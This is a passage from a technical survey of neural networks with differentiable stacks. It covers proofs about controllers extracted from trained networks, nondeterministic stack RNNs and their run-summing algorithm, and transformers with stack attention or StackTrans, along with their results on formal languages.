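### Extract first, then prove

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) train a controller, extract a discrete machine from it by a fixed rule, and prove that this machine carries out the intended algorithm on every valid input.

The controller works on a grid of cells that grows as needed. At each step it reads the symbol in its current cell, writes a symbol there and moves to another cell or stops. The training data show what an expert machine read, wrote and did next, but not its internal states. The tasks are addition and multiplication, in binary and decimal, and simulating arbitrary Turing machines whose rules are written on the grid.

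The controller has a separate matrix $A[x]$ for each input symbol $x$ and updates its hidden state by

$$h_t = A[x_t]\, h_{t-1}.$$

Two further sets of matrices turn $h_{t-1}$ into scores for the possible symbols and moves, and the controller takes the highest-scoring symbol and move. In a second, "softmax" version, each column of every matrix contains probabilities that add up to 1. The hidden state is then a probability distribution over an automaton's states.

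Some of these controllers learned binary addition from 25 examples with numbers of up to three digits, and then added numbers of 5,000 digits. The longest of these additions takes more than 50 million steps, and every step has to match the expert's.

Papazov and colleagues don't treat such tests as proof. They construct wrong controllers for binary addition and multiplication that reproduce every expert record up to the training length but stop too early on longer inputs. These controllers have only 14 states for addition and 38 for multiplication, compared with the experts' 11 and 32. They also prove that no algorithm can take any two grid machines and compute an input length up to which testing is enough, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

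The extraction uses one of two rules. For the ordinary controller, it runs the network on random inputs and collects the hidden states. It links any two hidden states within a chosen distance, and each connected group becomes a state of the automaton. It then merges states until none has two different successors for the same symbol. If the merging runs into an inconsistency, the extraction halves the distance and starts again. Unlike K-means, this procedure doesn't require choosing the number of states, but it leaves undefined any transition that never occurred in the sampled runs.

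For the softmax version, training continues with a penalty of $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$ on each set of probabilities. The penalty is zero only if one probability is 1 and the rest are 0. Its weight increases gradually during this training. Afterwards, replacing the largest probability in each column with 1 and the others with 0 turns the matrices into a table of moves.

The final step is a proof by induction that matches each state of the extracted machine, together with the content of the grid, to a phase of the expert's algorithm. The proof shows that every permitted move produces the expert's action and preserves the match. The two machines may have different numbers of states. Papazov and colleagues give eight such proofs, five for machines from the first rule and three for machines from the second. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, they verified the arguments, and a program checks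 the finite lists of transitions. The proofs imply that the extracted universal controllers correctly simulate every Turing machine over a binary alphabet on every nonempty binary input.

### What carries over to the network

The proofs are about the extracted machines. To apply them to the networks, Papazov and colleagues need one further assumption for each extraction rule.

| Claim | Support |
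|---|---|
| The extracted machine acts like the expert on every valid input | proofs for eight machines |
| The network acts like the extracted machine on every valid input | a proof that assumes graph stability or bounded leakage |
| Graph stability or bounded leakage holds | finitely many runs and measurements |

The assumption for the ordinary controller is graph stability, which means that adding the hidden states of any further run to the sample changes at most the names of the states in the extracted graph. In the published example, the graph stopped changing after 23 sampled runs. This is encouraging, but the assumption covers infinitely many other runs and is close to assuming the step agreement to be proved.

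Bounded leakage is the assumption for the softmax version. Let $e_{q_t}$ be the one-hot vector for the extracted machine's state at step $t$. The assumption is that

$$\|h_t - e_{q_t}\|_1 \le \lambda$$

for all valid inputs and all steps, where the left side adds up the absolute differences of all components. Let $\mu$ be the smallest lead that the correct action has over any other when the hidden state is exactly one-hot. All the scores come from probabilities, so a leakage of $\lambda$ can reduce this lead by at most $\lambda$. Rounding errors of up to $\rho$ in each of the two scores can reduce it by another $2\rho$. The network therefore always chooses the correct action if

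$$\mu > \lambda + 2\rho.$$

With a lead of 0.99, for example, even a leakage of 0.5 would be harmless.

The difficulty is that the leakage must stay below $\lambda$ forever, and nothing in the controller pushes $h_t$ back towards a one-hot vector. Consider a controller with two states that tracks whether it has seen an odd or even number of 1s. Suppose that at every step a fraction $\delta$ of the probability leaks from each state to the wrong successor. After $t$ steps, the correct state's lead over the other is

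$$(1-2\delta)^t \approx e^{-2\delta t}.$$

After annealing, the second-largest probabilities were around $10^{-7}$. With $\delta = 10^{-7}$, the lead would fall to 0.37 after five million steps. After 100 million it would be about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, too small a difference for 32-bit numbers near 0.5 to represent. Longer annealing reduced these probabilities to the smallest positive numbers the computer could store. The drift would then be far too slow to matter in practice, but a proof for runs of any length still has to assume that the drift stays bounded. In some controllers the drift may also correct itself, for example when all states lead to the same successor on some symbol.

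Stogin and colleagues' sigmoid provides this kind of bound. It makes the next state a nonlinear function of the current one and resets small errors at each step, whereas the softmax controller passes them on. Its drawback is the weak training signal. Papazov and colleagues chose a linear update partly because it lets them train on all the steps of a run in parallel.

### Finite-state controllers instead of stacks

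The framework does not cover networks with soft stacks. All the extracted machines are finite-state transducers, finite automata that produce an output at every step. Their memory is the grid, which is discrete because the controller always writes one whole symbol and makes one whole move. Errors can therefore build up only in the hidden state. In a network with a soft stack, they can also build up in the stack, so a proof would need to bound both.

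A finite-state controller on a grid can simulate a PDA by using a row of cells as its stack, but that would not explain a network that learned to use its own soft stack. Papazov and colleagues also use more informative training data than most work on stack networks. They show the learner every action of the expert, which for a PDA would mean showing it when to push and pop. The NNPDA and the Stack RNN had to learn this from labels or from the next symbol.

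The approach would be easiest to adapt to networks with discrete stacks, such as the one by Zeng and colleagues. The stack would replace the grid, and the transition table the extracted transducer. Checking the result against a target could be easier than for grid machines, because an algorithm can decide whether two deterministic PDAs accept the same language. For a soft stack, one would first have to prove from the weights that its cells stay close to whole symbols, as in Stogin and colleagues' theorem, or assume that they do.

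## Nondeterministic stack RNNs

The networks described so far each keep a single stack, though its contents may be a blend. *Learning Context-Free Languages with Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* (DuSell and Chiang, 2020) introduces a network that simulates all runs of a nondeterministic PDA at once, each with its own state and stack.

The network contains an explicit PDA with a few states and stack symbols, but the controller can change the PDA's rules at every step, and it can compare runs with one another, which a PDA can't do. Extraction is therefore less convenient than it looks, even though there seems to be nothing to cluster.

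### A weight for every move

The PDA has a set of states $Q$ and a stack alphabet $\Gamma$, which includes a bottom symbol ⊥. At each step the controller, an LSTM, outputs a weight for every move. From state $q$ with $x$ on top, the PDA can go to any state $r$ and push a symbol $y$, replace $x$ with $y$, or pop $x$. Replacing $x$ with itself leaves the stack unchanged. There are $|Q|\cdot|\Gamma|\cdot|Q|\cdot(2|\Gamma|+1)$ such moves, or 84 for two states and three stack symbols.

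I write $\Delta_t[q,x \to r,v]$ for the weight of a move at step $t$, where $v$ is $xy$ for a push, $y$ for a replacement and $\varepsilon$ for a pop. In the 2020 version, a softmax makes the weights for each pair $(q,x)$ add up to 1. The weight of a run is the product of the weights of its moves. The stack reading gives each symbol's share of the total weight:

$$r_t[y] = \frac{\text{total weight of runs with } y \text{ on top after step } t}{\text{total weight of all runs after step } t}.$$

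This reading is the only information about the PDA that the controller receives, and it receives it at the next step. DuSell and Cotterell later also connected the reading directly to the output, so that a prediction can use the stack's state after the current move.

The PDA makes one move per input symbol, and each move changes the height of its stack by at most one. DuSell and Chiang (2022) prove in *The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* that nondeterministic PDAs with these restrictions still recognize every context-free language. If the original PDA pushes several symbols at once, the restricted one can use a larger stack alphabet in which one symbol stands for the group.

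### Summing over all runs

With two states and three stack symbols, a run has up to 14 possible moves at each step. A string of 40 symbols therefore allows up to $14^{40}$ runs, or about $7 \times 10^{45}$. To add up the weights of all these runs, DuSell and Chiang adapted an algorithm that Bernard Lang published in 1974. A symbol further down the stack doesn't affect a run until it is on top again, so the algorithm can share calculations between runs with the same state and top symbol.

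The algorithm fills in a table $\gamma$. Let $A=(q,x)$ and $B=(r,y)$ each stand for a state together with the symbol on top of the stack. The entry $\gamma_{i,t}(A,B)$ is the total weight of all partial runs that start after step $i$ in state $q$ with $x$ on top and end after step $t$ in state $r$ with a single $y$ on top of that same $x$. In between, they may push and pop other symbols above $x$, but they never touch $x$ itself. In the 2022 version, the entries for $t \ge 1$ are

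$$\begin{aligned}
\gamma_{i,t}(A,B) ={}& \mathbb{1}[i=t-1]\,\Delta_t[A \to r,xy] \\
&+ \sum_{C} \gamma_{i,t-1}(A,C)\,\Delta_t[C \to B] \\
&+ \sum_{D} \sum_{i<k<t-1} \gamma_{i,k}(A,D)\,\gamma'_{k,t}(D,r),
\end{aligned}$$

$$\gamma'_{k,t}(D,r) = \sum_{C} \gamma_{k,t-1}(D,C)\,\Delta_t[C \to r,\varepsilon].$$

Here $C=(s,z)$ runs over all pairs of a state and a symbol, and $D$ over the pairs whose symbol is $y$. The three lines of the first formula cover the cases where the last move is a push, a replacement or a pop. For a pop, the run has put $y$ on top of $x$ by step $k$ and some symbol $z$ on top of $y$ by step $t-1$. The last move then removes $z$ and uncovers $y$.

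A second table adds up the weight of all complete runs that end in state $r$ with $y$ on top:

$$\alpha_t(B) = \sum_{i<t} \sum_{A} \alpha_i(A)\,\gamma_{i,t}(A,B).$$

The calculation starts at an artificial step −1, which places ⊥ on the stack with weight 1. The stack reading at step $t$ gives each symbol $y$ the sum of $\alpha_t(r,y)$ over the states $r$, divided by the total over all states and symbols.

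The time grows with the cube of the string length $n$ because the pop line involves three positions in the string, and the memory grows with the square because the table involves two. In full, the 2020 version takes $O(|Q|^4|\Gamma|^3n^3)$ time and $O(|Q|^2|\Gamma|^2n^2)$ memory. Calculating $\gamma'$ separately, as above, reduces the time to $O(|Q|^3|\Gamma|^3n^2 + |Q|^3|\Gamma|^2n^3)$. For 40 symbols, two states and three stack symbols, $\gamma$ has about 30,000 entries.

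The nondeterministic stack RNN is still slow in practice. DuSell measured about 1,000 seconds per epoch on marked palindromes with a GPU, compared with 169 seconds for the Stack RNN's stack and 51 for a plain LSTM, both on a CPU.

### Competing guesses about the middle

DuSell gives a two-state PDA that guesses the middle of even-length palindromes that have no center marker. It pushes in state 1, switches to state 2 on its first pop, and pops matching letters in state 2.

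Suppose that in state 1, when both moves are possible, the push has weight 0.6 and the pop 0.4. All other legal moves have weight 1 and illegal ones 0. (A trained network can only come close to 0.) On abba there are then two runs:

| Letter read | Run that keeps pushing | Run that guesses the middle after ab |
|---|---|---|
| a | state 1, ⊥ a, weight 1 | the same |
| b | state 1, ⊥ a b, weight 1 | the same |
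| b | state 1, ⊥ a b b, weight 0.6 | state 2, ⊥ a, weight 0.4 |
| a | state 1, ⊥ a b b a, weight 0.6 | state 2, ⊥, weight 0.4 |

The pop at the third letter comes from the last line of the formula for $\gamma$:

$$\gamma_{0,3}\big((1,⊥),(2,a)\big) = \gamma_{0,1}\big((1,⊥),(1,a)\big) \cdot \gamma_{1,2}\big((1,a),(1,b)\big) \cdot \Delta_3[1,b \to 2,\varepsilon] = 1 \cdot 1 \cdot 0.4.$$

After the last letter, the second run is in state 2 with ⊥ on top, which shows that abba is a palindrome. The first run is still available in case the string continues to abbaabba. The 2020 formulas could not represent the second run's last pop because they never let the original ⊥ return to the top. DuSell and Chiang fixed this in the 2022 version.

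With aaaa there are more guesses to keep track of. The table shows the weight of each run.

| Letters read | Still pushing | Middle after 1 | Middle after 2 | Middle after 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | | |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.24 | |
| 4 | 0.216 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.144 |

The guess that the middle came after one letter fails at the third letter, because that run's stack is already empty. After four letters, the weights of the three remaining guesses add up to 0.6. Dividing each weight by this total gives shares of 0.36, 0.40 and 0.24.

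### Five languages

DuSell and Chiang trained the network to predict the next symbol in five languages: marked palindromes, unmarked palindromes, palindromes with a long block of one repeated letter in the middle, Dyck-2, and the "hardest context-free language". A block of repeated letters allows many plausible guesses about where the middle is, as the aaaa example suggests.

Sheila Greibach constructed the hardest context-free language in 1973. Its strings consist of blocks that end in semicolons, and commas divide each block into pieces. One piece from each block counts, never the first or the last, and the rest are decoys. Joined together, the pieces that count must form a start sign followed by correctly nested brackets. With # as the start sign, one such string is

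`],#(,#[,);[,),(;`

In the first block, either `#(` or `#[` could be the right choice. The only option in the second block is `)`, so `#(` was right, but a machine reading from left to right has to choose before it reaches the second block. Greibach showed that an efficient parser for this language would give an efficient parser for every other context-free language.

The training sets had 10,000 strings of 40 to 80 symbols. The other networks were a plain LSTM, an LSTM with the neural stack of Grefenstette and colleagues, and an LSTM with the Stack RNN's stack. Every LSTM had 20 hidden units, which is too few to fully learn marked palindromes without a stack.

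DuSell and Chiang scored each network by its cross-entropy, the average of −log of the probability it gave to each correct symbol. They subtracted the cross-entropy of the true distribution, so a perfect network has a gap of 0 even on unmarked palindromes, where the best possible predictor is often unsure. A network that guessed every letter in the second half of a marked palindrome at random would have a gap of about 0.34.

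The nondeterministic network had the smallest gap on marked palindromes, unmarked palindromes and the hardest language. The Stack RNN's stack did better than the nondeterministic one on palindromes with a repeated letter, and all the networks with stacks learned Dyck-2 quickly. The nondeterministic network did best on marked palindromes even though a deterministic PDA can recognize them. DuSell and Chiang attribute this to easier training, since every possible sequence of moves contributes to the gradient.

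### What renormalizing changed

DuSell and Chiang (2021), in *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Differentiable Nondeterministic Stacks*, explain both this advantage and its limits with a derivative. For a move $\tau$ at an earlier step $i$,

$$\frac{\partial \log \alpha_t(r,y)}{\partial \log \Delta_i[\tau]} = \Pr\big(\tau \text{ at step } i \;\big|\; \text{the run ends in } r \text{ with } y \text{ on top}\big),$$

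where the probability of a run is proportional to its weight. Every move that could have led to the right symbol therefore gets some training signal. But if a prediction depends on many correct moves in a row, the probability can be tiny and the network learns slowly.

They dropped the softmax, so each weight can be any positive number and only the reading is normalized. They also included the state in the reading, which now gives a share for each pair of state and top symbol.

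The aaaa example shows why both changes could help. Under the softmax, a run passes all its weight on to its continuations, so a wrong guess keeps its share of the total even after it has failed. Without the softmax, the controller can give all the failed run's moves very small weights. The state matters because the top symbol alone doesn't show how much weight each run has. After four letters, one run with a on top is still pushing and allows any letter next, while another with a on top is already popping and requires an a.

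The renormalizing network came within 0.05 of the best possible cross-entropy on all five languages. For unmarked palindromes, it needed both changes. For palindromes with a repeated letter, adding the state was essential, and dropping the softmax mainly made training faster. On the hardest language, dropping the softmax helped by itself, but making both changes worked best.

A gap of 0.05 per symbol is small but doesn't prove that the network found the right PDA. For a string of 60 symbols and an end symbol, the total gap would be about 3, so the network would give the string about a twentieth of its true probability. On marked palindromes, the nondeterministic networks also did badly on strings longer than those in training. DuSell suspects that the controller tracks its position in the string and adjusts the weights to match. If so, an exact extraction would find different rules at different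 positions.

### Finding the best run

To find the run with the largest weight, one can replace every sum in the formulas for $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ with a maximum and record which term was largest. This works because the weights are non-negative, so $a \cdot \max(b,c) = \max(ab,ac)$, just as $a(b+c) = ab+ac$. Following the records backwards from the end of the string gives every state and stack action of the best run. DuSell's library for computing the sums also supports other pairs of operations, so this would probably take little new code.

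However, an automaton that follows the best run may predict something different from the network, because the controller responds to the reading. After aaaa, the best run places the middle after two letters and has ⊥ on top. This run has only 40 percent of the total weight, while the reading puts 60 percent on a.

Later letters can also change which run is best. After three letters, the best run is still pushing, with weight 0.36 against 0.24. After four letters, the best run is one that popped at the third letter. The network therefore has no single stack action at that step, so reports of step agreement should also give the best run's share of the total weight at every step. If this share stays close to 1, the network is nearly deterministic and the best run describes it well.

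DuSell and Chiang published a partial analysis of this kind for a marked palindrome. They plotted how much weight the networks gave to the correct type of action at each position over the first 30 epochs of training. The network with a softmax first learned to push and pop close to the marker, then slowly learned to do so farther away. The network without a softmax had the right actions almost everywhere from the beginning.

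The plot also shows two departures from the expected PDA. Neither network used the no-operation at the marker, apparently without harm. The network with a softmax never became as confident about pushing the first five letters as about the others, and DuSell suggests that its controller memorized those five. The plot covers one string and doesn't show which symbols the networks pushed, so it only partly establishes step agreement with a two-state machine.

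### From changing weights to one automaton

A best run describes what happened on one string. A PDA also needs rules that apply to every string, and here the changing weights are a problem. The renormalizing network computes them as

$$\Delta_t = \exp(W h_t + b),$$

where the hidden state $h_t$ depends on the whole string so far and on all earlier readings.

Extraction is easiest when the controller's weights depend only on the current input symbol. DuSell and Chiang use such a controller to prove that their network can recognize every context-free language. The controller gives weight 1 to each move that the target PDA allows on the current symbol and 0 to the rest. At the end of the string, the network accepts if any weight is on an accepting state with ⊥ on top of the stack. One could copy this PDA directly from the weights.

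To check whether a trained network works this way, one can collect the weights from many steps with the same input symbol and compare them. In the renormalizing version, one must first rescale them. Multiplying all the weights at one step by the same number doesn't change the reading, because every run makes exactly one move per step and the reading is normalized.

The weights may also depend on something simple the controller remembers, such as whether the marker has appeared. One can then sort the hidden states into $K$ groups and add the group to the PDA's state, which gives at most $K|Q|$ states. This works if the next group depends only on the current group and the input symbol.

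Extracting a pushdown automaton (PDA) generally fails if the next group of weights also depends on the stack reading, because the reading combines information from all the runs, while each run of a PDA has no access to the others. One can test for this by changing the reading at one step and checking whether the weights at later steps change. If they do, an accurate description may have to include a controller that observes the PDA from outside.

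### Languages that no PDA recognizes

DuSell and Chiang prove that such a controller makes the network more powerful than any PDA. The network can recognize the intersection of any finite number of context-free languages. For example, $a^nb^nc^n$ is the intersection of $a^nb^nc^m$ and $a^mb^nc^n$. One PDA can check that there are as many a's as b's, and another that there are as many b's as c's, but no single PDA can check both.

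The construction combines the two PDAs into one whose first move chooses which to simulate, so some runs follow the first PDA and others the second. At the end of the string, the reading shows separately whether each PDA has an accepting run, and the controller accepts only if both do.

On aabbc, the first PDA has an accepting run and the second does not, so the network rejects. If we copied the combined PDA from the network, it would accept aabbc, because a PDA accepts if any of its runs accepts. It would therefore recognize the union of the two languages rather than their intersection. So even when the weights depend only on the input symbol, a correct extraction also requires finding out how the controller uses the reading.

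The proof requires very precise numbers. To distinguish a small share from zero, the controller subtracts $1/b^n$ from it, where $b = |Q|(2|\Gamma|+1)$ is the largest number of moves available at a step. For $b = 14$ and a string of 40 symbols, $1/b^n$ is about $1.4 \times 10^{-46}$, which is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number. DuSell and Chiang object that an older proof of the power of recurrent networks assumes infinite precision, but their own construction for intersections has a similar weakness.

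They also trained networks on seven languages that no PDA recognizes, again with strings of 40 to 80 symbols. The nondeterministic network had three states and three stack symbols. In the table, "yes" means that at least one of ten training runs reached the lowest possible cross-entropy. Here $w'$ is $w$ written in different letters, and $w^R$ is $w$ reversed.

| Language | LSTM | One Stack RNN stack | Three Stack RNN stacks | Nondeterministic stack |
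|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^nc^n$ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| $w\#w^R\#w$ | no | no | yes | yes |
| $w\#^nw$, with $n$ the length of $w$ | no | no | yes | yes |
| $w\#w$ | no | no | no | yes |
| $ww'$ | no | no | no | yes |
| $ww^Rw$ | no | no | no | no |
| $ww$ | no | no | no | no |

The proof for intersections does not directly explain how the network learned $w\#w$, because its two PDAs never exchange symbols. DuSell and Chiang describe a machine with three stacks that does. It splits $w$ into two halves and has to guess where the first one ends. On abba#abba, its stacks look like this, from bottom to top:

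| Part just read | Stack 1 | Stack 2 | Stack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | a b | empty | empty |
| ba | empty | b a | b a |
| # | empty | b a | b a |
| ab | a b | empty | empty |
| ba | empty | empty | empty |

While reading the second part, the machine pushes each letter onto stack 2 and moves a letter from stack 1 to stack 3. After the marker, it compares the input with stack 3 and moves the letters on stack 2 back to stack 1 for use in the last part.

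A nondeterministic network could keep each of these stacks in a different group of runs. The controller would read the top symbols of one group and make another group push them. The best run would then show only one of the three stacks, and any PDA built from that run would miss the transfers between them. It isn't known whether the trained network worked this way. DuSell and Chiang infer the strategy from what the network learned, and did not trace its runs.

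### Two hundred letters with three stack symbols

In the same paper, a network with two states and three stack symbols learned marked palindromes over alphabets of up to 200 letters. It was the only network tested whose best training run was optimal at every alphabet size.

A PDA of this size can't recognize this language. After reading one letter, it has only 14 possible configurations, so some of the 40 letters must share a configuration. Nondeterminism doesn't help, because each word still needs its own configuration at the marker. If accepting runs for two words passed through the same configuration there, the PDA would also accept the first word followed by the reverse of the second.

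The network can get around this limit by storing a letter in the weights of many runs. Suppose that all runs push and pop at the same time and differ only in which symbols they push. On one letter, the controller pushes the symbols x, y and z with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and on the next letter with weights 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6:

| Step | Share of x, y and z on top |
|---|---|
| first push | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
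| second push | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |
| pop | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |

The pop restores the first distribution exactly, so each level of the stack can store a list of real numbers. With two states, the reading has six numbers that add up to 1, which is more than enough to represent 200 different codes.

DuSell and Chiang found evidence of this in a network trained on 40 letters. They collected its readings in the second half of 100 strings and plotted them in two dimensions. Readings for the same letter formed clusters, except at the first and last steps of the second half, which did not seem to matter for the predictions.

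The best run would be a poor description of this network because it doesn't distinguish letters whose codes put the most weight on the same stack symbol. In the small example, it has x on the stack for the first letter, and it would have x for any other letter whose code favors x. A better approach is to ignore the network's stack alphabet and treat each cluster of readings as one symbol. If the runs push and pop together, this gives the usual deterministic PDA for marked palindromes, with one stack symbol per letter. That PDA is not in the network's table of moves, but it may still have causal agreement with the network. To test this, one could replace the distribution at one level of the stack with the code for another letter and see whether the prediction for that position changes to match.

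DuSell and Chiang also built a version that attaches a vector to every stack symbol. The symbols still determine the possible moves, and the reading averages the vectors over all runs, separately for each state and top symbol. DuSell and Cotterell describe this as a generalization of the Stack RNN's stack. This version outperformed the other networks on Dyck languages with many kinds of bracket. Extracting an automaton from it would require both a table of moves for the symbols and clustering for the vectors.

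On English newspaper text, the vector version reached a perplexity of 120.1, compared with 120.7 for the Stack RNN's stack and 125.9 for an LSTM. These differences don't mean much, since an LSTM of the same size scored 121.0 in DuSell and Chiang's earlier experiments.

No version did much better than an LSTM on unmarked palindromes with large alphabets, apart from one good result with 40 letters. DuSell and Chiang suggest that the networks can't combine guessing the middle of the string with storing letters from a large alphabet. To guess the middle, a network has to divide weight among runs with different stack heights, and to store a letter, it divides weight among runs with different symbols. The stack reading mixes the two, so the controller may be unable to distinguish a code for one letter from an average over several guesses. Anyone who extracts stack symbols by clustering the readings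 would have the same problem.

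## Transformers with differentiable stacks

The controllers described so far read a string one symbol at a time and carry a hidden state from each step to the next, but a transformer has no such state. Each of its layers uses attention to give every position in the string a weighted average of vectors from other positions, with weights that it computes from the vectors. The layer then transforms the vector at each position separately and passes the results to the next layer.

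A transformer with a stack usually uses the vector at each position to determine a stack action and a value to push. The stack carries out these actions from left to right, and the network adds each stack reading to the vector at that position. The main designs differ in where they put the stack, and one of them doesn't run it along the string.

### A stack in place of attention

In *Stack Attention*, DuSell and Chiang replace the attention in one layer with a soft stack. If $x_t$ is the vector at position $t$ and $x'_t$ is a rescaled copy of it, the layer computes

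$$a_t = \mathrm{softmax}(W_a x'_t), \qquad v_t = \sigma(W_v x'_t), \qquad y_t = x_t + W_y r_t.$$

Here $r_t$ is the reading of a superposition stack after the first $t$ actions. A second version uses the nondeterministic stack with vectors.

The stack actions depend only on the layers below, so the transformer can compute all of them for a given string before it first updates the stack. What it reads from the stack can't influence any later action in the same layer. Unlike a PDA, a transformer with one superposition layer therefore can't choose its action based on the top symbol. After the marker in a palindrome, for example, it has to pop whether or not the letters match, and later layers have to detect any mismatch.

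This makes the stack easier to analyse than a stack RNN's, because one can list the actions without simulating feedback. With the nondeterministic stack, the layer also fixes all its weights in advance. But each weight applies to a move from a particular state and top symbol, so the moves in each run still depend on that run's own stack.

DuSell and Chiang tested both versions on the five languages they had used for their stack RNNs. The transformers had five layers, with the stack in the third, and about 33,000 to 43,000 parameters. The superposition stack beat ordinary attention on every language except the hardest context-free language, where the nondeterministic stack gave the best results of any network at the training lengths. On marked palindromes and Dyck-2, however, the nondeterministic stack did badly on strings longer than those in training.

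They also plotted the actions of the transformers with a superposition stack on one marked palindrome and one Dyck-2 string. On the palindrome, the transformer pushed every letter before the marker, did nothing at the marker and popped afterwards, as the two-state machine does. On the Dyck-2 string, it pushed on opening brackets and popped on closing ones. The plots are good evidence of the actions on these two strings, but they don't show what the pushed vectors contain or how later layers use the stack readings. There are no such plots for the nondeterministic stack.

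On English newspaper text, a transformer with the nondeterministic stack reached a perplexity of 88.5, compared with 92.8 for an ordinary transformer and 98.7 for one with the superposition stack. The transformer with the nondeterministic stack was also about 30 times slower to train than the ordinary one. Neither stack consistently improved translation from German to English.

### A stack of positions

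Li, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Transformer with Stack Attention*, keep the ordinary attention and add a stack at the end of every layer. Their stack holds positions in the string instead of vectors. Let $\alpha_i(n)$ be the weight on position $n$ being on top after step $i$, where $n = 0$ stands for an empty stack. The update is

$$\alpha_i = a_i[\text{push}]\,e_i + a_i[\text{no-op}]\,\alpha_{i-1} + a_i[\text{pop}]\Big(\alpha_{i-1}(0)\,\alpha_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\alpha_{i-1}(j)\,\alpha_{j-1}\Big),$$

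where $e_i$ has a 1 at position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The sum handles pops. If position $j$ is on top, popping it uncovers whatever was on top just before step $j$, and $\alpha_{j-1}$ is a record of that. The stack reading is the average of the hidden vectors at all positions, weighted by $\alpha_i$.

Suppose a transformer reads abcba and its two pops have weight 0.9, with the remaining 0.1 on no-operation:

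| Symbol read | Action | Weight on empty | Weight on position 1 (a) | Weight on position 2 (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | push | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b | push | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c | no-operation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b | pop, 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| a | pop, 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

Li and colleagues prove that if every action is one-hot, $\alpha_i$ marks exactly the top of the corresponding discrete stack. When actions are soft, $\alpha_i(n)$ is the total weight of all action sequences that leave position $n$ on top. This is because whether position $j$ is on top depends only on the actions from step $j$ onwards, and what lies beneath it depends only on the earlier actions, so the weights multiply. In the last row, 0.81 is the weight of popping twice, 0.18 of popping once and 0.01 of not popping.

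A superposition stack computes the same average, so one can calculate these position weights for any such stack from its recorded actions, even if the network stores only blended vectors. The weights show which symbol's vector the network is reading and how much of the reading comes from other positions.

Li and colleagues trained five-layer transformers on inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested them on inputs of 41 to 100. When the transformer filled in all the output symbols at once, adding the stack raised accuracy on reversing strings from 54.8 to 100 percent. Accuracy rose from 50.4 to 93.1 percent on a task where the model is given a stack and a series of commands and must output the final stack. On arithmetic modulo 5 with brackets, accuracy rose only from 30.1 to 34.3 percent, while a Stack RNN reached 91.0 percent.

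They also plotted $\alpha_i$ in every layer for one random test string per task. To reverse abbaa, the transformer used its five stacks in three different ways:

| Layer | While reading the input | While producing the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | push each letter | leave the stack unchanged |
| 3 | push each letter | pop one letter per step |
| 4 and 5 | push at every position | push at every position |

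Only the third layer looks like a PDA that reverses strings. In the last two layers, each position reads back the vector $h_i$ it has just pushed. The layer adds this reading to $h_i$ to get $2h_i$, so the stack contributes no new information. In the task with commands, the first layer's stack appeared to carry out the commands in the input. The plots for arithmetic were harder to interpret, though the stack matched some of the brackets.

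On English text, the stack mostly helped models that started from random weights and had little training data. It always hurt pretrained models. For instance, when Li and colleagues added the stack to GPT-2 and fine-tuned the model, its perplexity on newspaper text rose from 21.3 to 32.4.

### StackTrans: a stack between layers

*StackTrans*, whose conference version is called *Recursive Transformer*, leaves the transformer's layers unchanged and puts a stack between them. The stack has a fixed number of cells, $S$, numbered from 0 at the top to $S-1$ at the bottom. It works like the Stack RNN's stack, with softmax action weights $a_t$ that depend on a hidden vector $h_t$, and $h_t$ itself is the value to push. Only the bottom cell needs a new rule, because there is nothing below it:

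$$\mathrm{St}_{t+1}[S-1] = a_t^{\text{push}}\, \mathrm{St}_t[S-2] + a_t^{\text{no-op}}\, \mathrm{St}_t[S-1].$$

A push discards whatever was in the bottom cell, and a pop fills that cell with zeros.

A mask $M_t$ tracks which cells are in use. It follows the same rules as the stack, with 1 in place of $h_t$. If the stack starts empty, $M_t[i]$ is the total weight of the action sequences that leave more than $i$ items on it, and $M_t[i-1] - M_t[i]$ is the total weight of those that leave exactly $i$. An extraction method could use these differences to check whether the stack has a definite height or is a blend of several.

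The network reads all the cells, not just the top one, because reading only the top made training unstable. It scores each cell with a learned vector $w$ and takes a weighted average:

$$\beta_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i\big(w \cdot (M_t[i]\,\mathrm{St}_t[i])\big), \qquad R_t = \sum_i \beta_i\, \mathrm{St}_t[i], \qquad h'_t = g\,h_t + R_t.$$

(The paper gives $w$ one number per cell, but the formula works only if $w$ has one per component of a stack item.) In practice the design uses several such stacks side by side, each with its own actions and a shorter version of $h_t$. A PDA has one stack and reads only the top, so rounding the actions would not turn this design into a PDA.

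A bigger difference is that, in the trained version of the model, $t$ counts layers instead of positions in the string. Each token has its own stack, which receives the token's hidden vector from the first layer, then the one from the second, and so on. Running the stack along the string would have prevented the model from training on all tokens at once. With separate stacks, however, the model can't push at one letter and pop at a later one, as a PDA does to recognize palindromes. Only attention carries information from one token to another. The paper argues that attention partly makes up for the lack of a shared stack, and it lists the approximation among the model's limitations.

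An automaton extracted from such a stack would describe how one token's vector changes from layer to layer, not how the model reads a string. It would also be a finite automaton, because the main model has 24 cells per stack, and with two stack symbols these have $2^{25} - 1 = 33{,}554{,}431$ possible contents, however long the string is. Even if the model carried the stack from token to token, the stack would lose the outermost brackets once they were nested more than 24 deep.

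### StackTrans on formal languages and text

For the formal languages, *StackTrans* uses five layers and a model width of 64. It trained on inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested on inputs of up to 500. The table gives the best accuracy of ten runs, in percent. The column for Li and colleagues' stack contains their own published results.

| Task | Transformer | Stack RNN | Li and colleagues' stack | StackTrans |
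|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50 | 100 | | 100 |
| Reverse a string | 55 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Carry out stack commands | 53 | 85 | 93 | 92 |
| Arithmetic with brackets | 30 | 42 | 30 | 60 |
| Find the missing letter in a repeated string | 53 | 67 | | 100 |
| Sort | 79 | 75 | | 89 |
| Binary addition | 48 | 51 | | 48 |

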